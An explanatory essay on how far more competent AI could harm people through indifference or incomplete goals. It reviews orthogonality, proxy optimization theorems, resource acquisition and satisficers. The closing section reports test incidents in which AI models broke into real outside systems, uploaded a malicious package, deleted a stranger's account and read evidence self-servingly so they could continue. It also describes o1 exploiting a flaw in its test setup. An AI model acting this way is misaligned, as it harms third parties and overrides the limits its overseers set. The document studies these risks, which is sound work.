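# How far more competent AI systems could harm people without hostility

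## What it means to be harmed without hostility

One of the main arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people rests on its competence rather than on any hatred of them. A system far more capable than people could wreck the conditions they live in while pursuing ends in which they count for little. The standard illustration is an ant nest on the route of a new road. The engineers have nothing against ants, but the nest is in the way, and nothing the ants could do or offer would change the plan. In an online question-and-answer session in October 2015, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". In his version of the illustration, a hydroelectric project floods an anthill, though the person in charge of the project does not hate ants.

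The argument has five steps:

1. Some AI systems become far more competent than people.
2. In pursuit of their ends, these systems change the world greatly.
3. Their ends give human welfare little or no weight.
4. The usual reasons for which a stronger party spares a weaker one lose their force.
5. The changes therefore harm people, perhaps fatally.

The engineers meet the first four conditions with respect to the ants. It is much harder to tell whether AI systems will ever meet them with respect to people, and some published versions of the argument do less to settle this than they seem to. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reconstruct the argument from four premises: people can build an AI with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence; they may then be unable to control it; its intelligence is logically independent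 of its goals; and AI systems are likely to converge on intermediate goals that conflict with human interests. These premises show only that people *could* build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Showing that they probably will requires an estimate of how likely each step is, and Vold and Harris have no separate premise for step 4.

People disagree mainly about those estimates. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capability will arrive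 and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast and the reasoning its guests expressed, but its findings fit the argument here, since hardly anyone defends the outcome in step 5.

### Competence and goals

Competence here means the ability to bring about chosen results across many kinds of tasks, whatever those results are. Two common thresholds are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do all the work that people can do, and superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain that matters.

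As of December 2026, AI is better than most people at some kinds of work and much worse at others. The strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a broader test, in which AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects and are scored on the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The best public models still fall short on more than half of these projects, all of which are done at a computer, so they are not AGI. The leading developers have stronger models that they have not released.

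The classic route from there to superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and so on. Vold and Harris report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted this, speculating that problems may grow in complexity so fast that every kind of intelligence reaches a limit. But Step 1 does not require an explosion. Slower progress to the same level would be enough, and the main difference would be that people had more time to react.

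The idea that competence is separate from goals is called the orthogonality thesis, and its best-known statement is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or calculating the digits of pi.

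Bostrom argues that a mind so capable might still not grasp moral truths or act on them. It could be skilled at reaching its ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths, or have some other desire strong enough to override them. This seems right, but the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and developers do not pick minds at random. They train systems to be helpful. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, the host asked Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the argument, why it should not give us hope that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about the wider case, granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). The remaining dispute is over whether developers can make them nice on purpose. A system is misaligned when it pursues ends that conflict with what its developers or users intended.

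### Hostility, indifference and imperfect concern

Hostility means wanting people harmed as an end in itself, whereas indifference means giving human welfare no weight when choosing what to do. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review of the debate for policymakers, finds that nearly all serious writers on the subject dismiss the hostile robot uprising as a fantasy that projects human emotions onto machines, and see the danger in indifference. Eden illustrates this with how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without trying to.

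An indifferent system could harm people deliberately as well as by accident. Some of the harm would be a side effect, a change that an action causes but that was no part of its goal, as with the flooded anthill. For an example of deliberate harm, in an interview for Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such an AI would do better with no humans around, because humans might switch it off, and then there would be fewer paper clips. An attack for that reason would look hostile to its victims. Under the definition above it is still indifference, because the harm is a means to the goal and the system would stop harming people as soon as doing so no longer helped.

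A third possibility is imperfect concern, in which the system gives people some weight, but too little, or misjudges what is good for them. Eden describes a well-meaning superintelligence that knows nothing of human values such as freedom and autonomy, and concludes that a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs is best for everyone. Cases like this often result from a proxy objective, a stated or learned goal that captures only part of what people care about. Even a system that accurately copied its makers' values could do harm. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks, whose values allowed slavery, had built those values into machines that then ran the world.

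A being that cares about people only slightly might still leave them a lot. The argument is therefore much stronger if "little or no weight" in step 3 means no weight than if it means little.

### Why a stronger party might hold back

Most people live near others who could hurt them and don't. There are roughly four reasons why one party spares another:

- it cares about the other;
- it gains something from the other;
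- it fears the consequences of doing harm;
- harming the other would bring it nothing.

Concern is the most reliable of these because it does not depend on the balance of power. A dog, for example, is in its owner's power all its life but usually does fine because its owner cares about it.

Being useful to a more competent party does not reliably protect someone. Because of comparative advantage, a party can gain from trading with another even when it is better at making everything. But people also gain from pigs, which they kill for meat, and gained from sea minks, which they hunted to extinction for fur. Usefulness protects someone when the benefit depends on their being alive, well and willing, but it can endanger them when the benefit comes from their body or their land.

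Fear covers punishment, retaliation and loss of reputation. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, AI Impacts, 2024) includes some encouraging precedents. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and most colonized countries eventually gained independence. Companies are more competent than any individual, yet people mostly avoid being overpowered by them. These are fair points against the idea that the more competent party always wins. But the stronger parties in these cases are made up of humans, who need workers and customers and can go to prison, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint would carry over to AI systems.

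The last reason protects the ant nest a mile from the road. Whether people would be protected in the same way depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. In an exchange that Caplan reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who did much to found the study of AI risk, argues that an AI need not hate a person to kill them, because leaving them alive has an opportunity cost when their atoms could become paper clips. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep finding uses for resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paper clips, and has made them, could go on using resources to recount them, each time becoming slightly more certain of the total. As Bostrom says, this argument works only if further checking uses up nothing the system values. Bostrom also allows that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks technology that makes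 resources easy to acquire, or faces rivals of similar power.

People's usefulness protects them because it is a source of gain. If AI systems came to do everything better and more cheaply, people could lose that major protection, but concern, fear and the pointlessness of harm would still have to fail before step 4 was true. Arguments that jump from "AI will not need us" to "AI will get rid of us" skip all three. However, gain and fear protect people only while circumstances support them. Bostrom warns that a system which cooperates because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do better by destroying humanity, and that its behavior until then could look like kindness.

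### From Butler to Russell

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, made the usefulness argument in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler predicted that machines would become the superior race and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. The machines would have no evil passions, jealousy or avarice, and would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them. Butler argued that if every animal in Great Britain died, the human loss of life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off without humans. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Butler thought that prospect very remote, but noted that people had every interest in bringing it about. The letter ends by calling for the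 destruction of every machine.

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and, citing Butler, said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. According to Vold and Harris, academics then wrote little on the subject for many years.

The modern form of this idea dates from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It contains the most quoted line in this literature, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Yudkowsky was picturing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. Its changes would be fatal unless it chose them with specific regard to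 their effects on living things. The line is much less persuasive for an AI without power on that scale, because a human body is a poor source of raw material compared with a mine.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues, in John Danaher's summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, could easily have goals quite unlike human ones, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. People are made of useful resources, and they depend for survival on many more "local resources". This dependence is a much more plausible route to harm, because people could lose a contest over land, energy or water even if the AI had no use for their atoms. Muehlhauser and Bostrom made the same point in 2014 with the example of an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which would seek for its own use the resources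 that people live on. The actual proof, twelve years later, is striking evidence of competence, but it has little bearing on the rest of their example, which was about a system with the power to take whatever it could use.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that a system optimizing for some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. This kind of harm requires only an incomplete objective, not exotic technology or a conflict over resources.

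### When large impacts are dangerous ones

AI Impacts gives a much shorter argument that doesn't depend on goals. It is that AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

This argument is weak as it stands, and Grace, Young and Hart themselves explain why. Continuing to produce the world's electricity has an enormous impact compared with stopping, but nobody thinks electricity producers threaten human existence because of it. Small acts such as leaving the house can also have huge consequences through the butterfly effect, but that isn't a reason to avoid them.

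Still, electricity is a less reassuring example than it seems. Coal-fired power stations have helped to warm the climate, though no utility intended this. Human control has kept electricity from being an existential threat. The people who run it breathe the smoke and endure the blackouts, can foresee much of the damage, and can close a plant, though slowly.

To show that large changes are dangerous, one must also show that they affect something people cannot live without, that whoever or whatever directs them gives that need little weight, and that people cannot stop or reverse them in time. The second condition is step 3 again. In support of the third, the same list includes the argument that AI could make events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. It also includes the counterargument that AI may speed up the ways in which people take part. Another entry compares humanity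 to a child monarch who has far more capable advisers and makes few of the decisions despite holding the office.

With those additions, the size of a change starts to matter. People need air, water, food and temperatures within fairly narrow limits. A small change made for some unrelated purpose will usually keep conditions within those limits, but there is no particular reason to expect that of a very large change unless whoever chooses it cares about the limits.

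## Why pursuing a goal disturbs what the goal leaves out

A system can damage things that its goal leaves out, because work on the goal uses up resources that those things also need. Suppose a farm manager's only instruction is to grow as much wheat as possible. The instruction doesn't cover the river beside the farm, so the manager has no reason to leave water in it when another litre on the field would grow a little more wheat. The manager will keep pumping until the river is dry or more water stops helping the wheat. The instruction doesn't cover the colour of the farmhouse door either, but the manager has no reason to repaint it, because that would not affect the harvest.

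This is the reasoning behind Russell's remark that a system optimizing some variables will often push the others to extreme values. It doesn't always happen, but an omitted variable is in danger when the goal competes with it for something and the system can still gain by taking more. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell blames this problem on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers build systems to optimize a fixed, known objective. He argues that this approach will become untenable in real-world applications because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly.

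The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes the remark even in this form, objecting that a system will go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The objection has some merit, since a manager who is unsure about next year's rain might leave some water in the river as a reserve. But the manager would be protecting the river only as a possible source of wheat, and would still have no reason to worry about the fish. Another essay, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that a goal might require only ordinary values of its variables, in which case nothing need become extreme. This is only partly reassuring because, as the title suggests, a system can also optimize for certainty. Bostrom's AI, for example, has an ordinary target of 32 paper clips but keeps recounting them.

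### A worked example

Suppose people value two goods, and their welfare is ln x + ln y, where x and y are the amounts of each and ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before. Welfare falls without limit as either amount approaches zero, so people need some of both. The goods draw on a common stock, so x + y = 10. A system starts at x = 1 and maximizes x alone.

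| x | y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At the start, x is scarce, and a little more of it is worth about nine times as much as the y it replaces, so the system helps people by trading y for x. Welfare peaks at x = 5, where the two goods are equally valuable at the margin, and every step after that lowers it. At x = 9 welfare is back at its starting level, and beyond that, each tenfold cut in y lowers it by roughly another 2.3.

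An optimizer strong enough to push x from 9.9 to 9.999 ruins its users for a gain of only 1 percent in x. If a weaker optimizer with the same goal could get no further than x = 5, its users would see the measured good and their own welfare rise together, and might reasonably conclude that a stronger version would be better still.

Researchers have produced a similar curve with trained models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized increasingly hard against a learned proxy objective. The proxy score kept rising, while true performance peaked and then declined. The setting was artificial, because "true" performance was the score from a second, fixed model that stood in for human judges. The experiment shows that the curve can turn downward in practice, but it doesn't show that the decline ends in ruin.

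How badly the example ends depends on how welfare is measured and whether anything limits the fall in y. If welfare were √x + √y instead, it would start at 4, peak at about 4.5 and fall to about 3.2 when y ran out, leaving people somewhat worse off than at the start. And if a law that the system could not evade kept y at 2 or more, the system would stop at x = 8, leaving people better off than at the start. Harm can be unlimited only if people cannot do without what is being lost and nothing stops its decline.

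### When an incomplete goal becomes ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. In its model, a human values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a physical constraint rules out having a lot of everything. The human can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective includes some of the attributes but not all. The robot changes the world step by step and is assumed to eventually maximize the proxy or, if the proxy has no maximum, increase it without limit.

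Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this freed to raise an attribute the goal does mention, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They say this result is not surprising and may not even be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

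The main theorem identifies when the result is arbitrarily bad. It has two conditions:

- For every level of welfare, the set of possible states that provide at least that much must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

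When both conditions hold, a robot that fully optimizes any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push people's welfare to or below any given level, however low. If the first condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete proxy forever while people's welfare kept returning to a tolerable level. The worked example meets both conditions once the two goods are measured on a logarithmic scale.

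Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a version of diminishing returns guarantees compactness. Roughly, welfare and the constraint must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and each attribute must matter less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as people get more of it. Many things that people care about are at least somewhat like this, so the first condition is not strange, but the second is more demanding.

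Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only the first two in the proxy. Welfare is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. As the system optimizes, welfare rises, levels off and then falls, whichever pair of attributes the designer chooses. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If diversity and well-being dropped to zero and the other two were equal and as high as the limit allows, welfare would be about 14, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe.

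The theorem does not show how much optimization it takes to reach the downturn, or whether any real system could optimize that much. It also assumes a fixed constraint on resources, though advanced technology might greatly increase them. Growth alone would not solve the problem, because even if the total in the worked example rose from 10 to 1,000, a system maximizing x would still have a reason to drive y to zero.

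It also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if the robot leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, which is the idea behind penalties on side effects, or if they can keep revising its objective. In the worked example, they could tell the robot to maximize x and then stop it at x = 5. For this to work in general, the robot must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not hinder changes to its objective. If it wasted resources, it might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. These requirements are modest for most software today, but the worry about superintelligence is largely that it might violate them.

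### Goals that mention everything

Putting everything people value into the objective is not enough to fix this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy can include every valued attribute and still lead to a very bad outcome, because it can trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Within a bounded set of possible states, if a state is very bad for people but is the best one under some set of trade-off rates, then there is a proxy that leads to it.

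In the two-good example, a proxy that gives some weight to y can still be disastrous, but it need not be. If the system maximizes a·ln x + (1 − a)·ln y, it gives y some weight whenever a is less than 1, and it stops at x = 10a. When a is 0.99, it stops at x = 9.9, and welfare is about zero despite the weight on y. When a is 0.7, it stops at x = 7 with welfare of about 3.0, not far below the best possible. Any value of a from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves people at least as well off as they were at the start. The theorem establishes that disastrous proxies exist, but it leaves open the practical question of how often developers will end up with one.

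*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses that question in terms of how much information a proxy carries about people's true objective. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless that amount is astronomical. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". However little information people can convey, under a fairly mild condition some proxy improves on the present state of the world, provided that the system's capabilities are limited enough. In the worked example, likewise, the same goal is useful up to a point.

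Neither result means that optimizing a proxy always backfires. Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is too sweeping if taken literally. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which further optimization makes the true goal worse, cases in which it stops helping, and cases in which the proxy stays informative throughout and the true goal reaches its maximum. The outcome depends on how the gap between proxy and goal behaves at extreme values, which are rare in ordinary data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a proxy under the same optimization pressure it will face in use. A positive correlation in past data is limited evidence of what will happen when a system starts choosing actions to raise the measure.

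### An agent with no interest in a region

In the examples so far, people and the AI system draw on the same resources. But an indifferent AI might have plenty to do elsewhere and leave people alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model to test this possibility.

One formal model divides the universe into regions, one of which can stand for the place where humans live. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Actions can consume or produce resources, and having more resources makes more actions possible. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every possible final state of that region.

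The central concept is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it borrows and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, can get a cheap lunch there, and can use the extra resources to achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

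An agent that cares a little about the region will still take resources from it. Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 105 with them. It will take them unless the state of the region itself can change its total value by at least 5.

These theorems prove only that the agent takes *something*, and putting one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy them. The result that it strips a region comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent gains energy by burning a bit, which destroys it, and can spend that energy on turning a zero into a one elsewhere. Its goal is to have as many ones as possible in the regions it values. As long as the other regions contain enough zeros to work on, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. If it does value the region,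 it still burns or converts nearly every zero there, so people living there would be safe only if they also wanted ones.

The model allows several exceptions:

- Taking the region's resources may cost more than they are worth.
- The agent may value the region strongly enough, and in a way that suits the people in it.
- Trade may bring in more than force.
- The agent may not be a maximizer at all.

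Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the first exception is unlikely to save people, because sunlight and living matter on Earth offer so much energy. They also argue that abundant resources in space are no reason for an agent to leave Earth's resources alone, as long as it would gain more from taking them than it would use up in the process. This is correct for an agent that can do both, but the comparison has to account for any human resistance and any risk of failure. They think the third exception holds only if the agent is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

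They acknowledge that the model also assumes a nearly omniscient agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and that it handles other agents only by supposing that the first one can predict the results of its actions. They argue that a system that only approximates a maximizer would do the same things if it could figure out how, but the model cannot show when a real, limited system would start doing them.

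### Whether advanced AI will maximize anything

Real systems do not have to pursue a goal as far as they can, as the systems discussed so far do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that exactly maximizing a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum of systems for keeping a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a machine that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire. Systems near the lower end, which Grace calls "weak pseudo-agents", could do much useful work. For example, a house-tidying robot could run on a huge collection of reflexes, such as what to do when it is in the hallway, without ever looking for new ways to make the house tidier.

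Grace argues that the market will punish more goal-directed systems as well as reward them, though people often mention only the rewards. If systems that maximize a goal tend to produce bad results whenever the goal is slightly wrong, customers will experience smaller versions of those failures long before any catastrophe, and will prefer less goal-directed systems. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that the systems people choose would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customer.

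In one of Grace's scenarios, most demand in the economy was for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring about an outcome. The agents that now take on whole freelance projects count against that. But carrying out a long task is very different from maximizing something across the whole world, and Grace's claim that there is a lot of room between the two still stands.

Grace's other main objection is that small differences in values may do little harm. People's values differ, so each person must find some range of values around their own acceptable. The question is whether training can get an AI into that range. Yudkowsky argues that the range is easy to miss. For example, leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values might produce a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares such an omission to drawing a face without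 a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and a system that learned values from plentiful data might likewise make only slight errors.

The 0.7 and 0.99 cases above show that both sides could be right about different errors. Getting the weights moderately wrong does little harm, but giving almost no weight to a necessity is ruinous. Grace's analogy is a good reason to doubt that trained systems will fail to learn something important. It is weaker evidence about extremes, because a generator that imitates ordinary faces is not searching for the face that scores highest on some measure. Grace also allows that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, and the gap between its actual values and the intended ones could then be any size.

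Training a system to maximize something also doesn't guarantee that the system will maximize it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that training yields a model that satisfies its learning objective. Missing the objective doesn't by itself make a system safer, since the system could pursue some other goal just as hard. But it could also fail to pursue any goal consistently.

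Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this second kind of failure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split models' errors into bias, which is error in a consistent direction, and variance, which is error that changes between runs. A system that coherently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. They found that the share due to variance changed with model size differently across experiments, and concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate it. They expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. These findings are evidence against the picture of a single-minded maximizer, but an industrial accident is also harm without hostility, and a more competent system could cause a bigger one.

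Even for an ideally rational agent, the claim that it will seek resources may be less useful for prediction than it seems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that this claim might have limited predictive use. One difficulty is that there is not always a fact about which of an agent's options gives it more power.

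### Systems that stop at "good enough"

If maximizing is dangerous, developers could try to build a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan that meets some threshold. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. In the two-good example, a system that stopped at x = 5 would be ideal. One with a threshold of x = 9.9 would do less damage than a maximizer but would still leave people much worse off than at the start, so the threshold has to be in the right place.

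Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that developers are unlikely to end up with easygoing systems. In its main example, a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second flaw in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the program and had that copy print out the secret it was after. Nobody had specifically asked for such persistence, which Yudkowsky attributes to training on hard problems, since that training rewards noticing errors and trying other routes. He expects a company that wants AI to cure cancer to keep training for more of this persistence, and competitors to do so even if one company settles for an easygoing system.

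This is good evidence that training can produce tenacity, but not that it produces goals that can never be satisfied. o1 had a small goal, which it fulfilled by reading the secret, and a system can work extremely hard on a bounded task like this and then stop.

Yudkowsky has a more technical argument against satisficers, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares also mention. A satisficer could get a good enough result by building a powerful maximizer, and nothing in its goal rules that out. Similarly, a lazy person who could create tireless servants might find that the laziest thing to do. Yudkowsky adds that training may give a system many separate desires, and that a single insatiable one would be enough to keep it wanting more. According to *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pushing the world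 in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, but not too much. That may be true, but the supplement offers it as a judgment about what research has tended to find.

Even a system that really was satisfied might not be safe, because a low threshold limits what the system needs but not how it gets it. Another page of the supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, says that an AI might be able to achieve everything it wants without killing people but not bother to do it that way.

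The opposite view is that developers can make use of an AI's limited desires. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares these desires to hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, but a hungry person can be perfectly decent, and hunger causes trouble mainly when someone has no legitimate way to eat. If an AI has unintended desires that take little to satisfy, developers could satisfy them so that it has no reason to evade their control. This would not help with an insatiable desire, so the disagreement depends on whether training tends to produce one.

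In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans argues that even a maximizer might restrain itself. He starts from a model of a "jungle" economy, in which the stronger party can take everything from the weaker. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources takes them all. But a newly built paper-clip maker lacks that strength and must acquire it. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialized AIs, so to gain power it must create one that specializes in doing so.

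The paper-clip maker then has the same problem with its creation that people have with AI. The new system would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would seize the paper-clip maker's resources too, and there would be no paper clips. A paper-clip maker that understood this would never switch the new system on. It would still create AIs for research, which do not seize resources, but would otherwise have to get what it needed through voluntary trade.

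The argument is ingenious but depends heavily on its assumption about self-improvement. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goals, and that the paper cannot settle whether this is possible. An AI might also be better than people at giving its creations the right goals. Gans doubts this, arguing that a power-gathering AI would never be quite certain that its work was finished and so would not switch itself off. The model also covers only the seizure of resources, so it leaves out other harms, such as a paper-clip maker poisoning a river even though it bought all its steel honestly.

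Gans's argument and Yudkowsky's argument about satisficers both depend on whether an AI can give the right goal to another AI it creates, which is unknown. Creating a maximizer reliably gets a satisficer a good enough result only if the satisficer can do this. If it can't, it has the same reason as Gans's paper-clip maker to leave the maximizer switched off. If it can, Gans's reassurance fails and Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger.

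### What simple models can and cannot test

None of these models was meant to be realistic, but that need not disqualify them. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain to test the argument at all. They use the analogy of a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a diagram with a stationary Moon cannot test that objection, however accurate it is otherwise.

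The hypothesis they consider is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The usual argument for it is that people will specify their values imperfectly, that a system with the wrong goal will have reasons to disrupt its surroundings, that people cannot survive extreme disruption, and that a powerful enough system will get around any restrictions. An informative model therefore has to meet some demanding conditions:

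- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" cannot be basic elements of the model, since part of the argument is that they are hard to define.
- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent extinction.
- There must be at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as acting through other agents, making copies, tampering with the restrictions or doing something that the designers did not foresee.

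By these standards the two-good example fails, because it treats human welfare as a simple function of two numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise treat their attributes as basic elements, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares place their agent outside the world, where nothing can tamper with its goal. These models can show that the conclusion follows from certain assumptions and which assumptions it needs, but not that those assumptions hold in the real world.

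Each condition also makes a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex for anyone to prove much about. Experiments are a poor substitute, since a decisive one might require building the kind of AI that would be dangerous if the argument is right. Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study each separately. One such part is whether trained systems err consistently or at random, which they can measure without building anything that could threaten humanity.

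## Damage done by today's AI systems, and attempts to limit side effects

AI systems have already harmed outsiders while working on unrelated tasks, and the best-documented cases come from tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. They were not told which systems they could attack, and they ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

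In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages, installed it, and the model then entered one firm's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account after mistaking the company for a fictional one with nearly the same name.

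The other two models were more hesitant. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target had shut down, but stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

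Nothing in these cases suggests hostility. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. It still judged their behavior misaligned because their reasoning was biased and they were reckless. They interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to carry on, and they tended to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

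### Mistake or recklessness

Anthropic's experiments on the Mythos 5 run changed its view of the incidents. In July, it had described the first three as closer to operational failures and offered roughly the obvious defence, that the models thought everything was simulated, as they had been given reason to think.

First, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of them as real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence but mostly didn't when doing so would have meant stopping.

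Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. The model stopped going ahead with that upload only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

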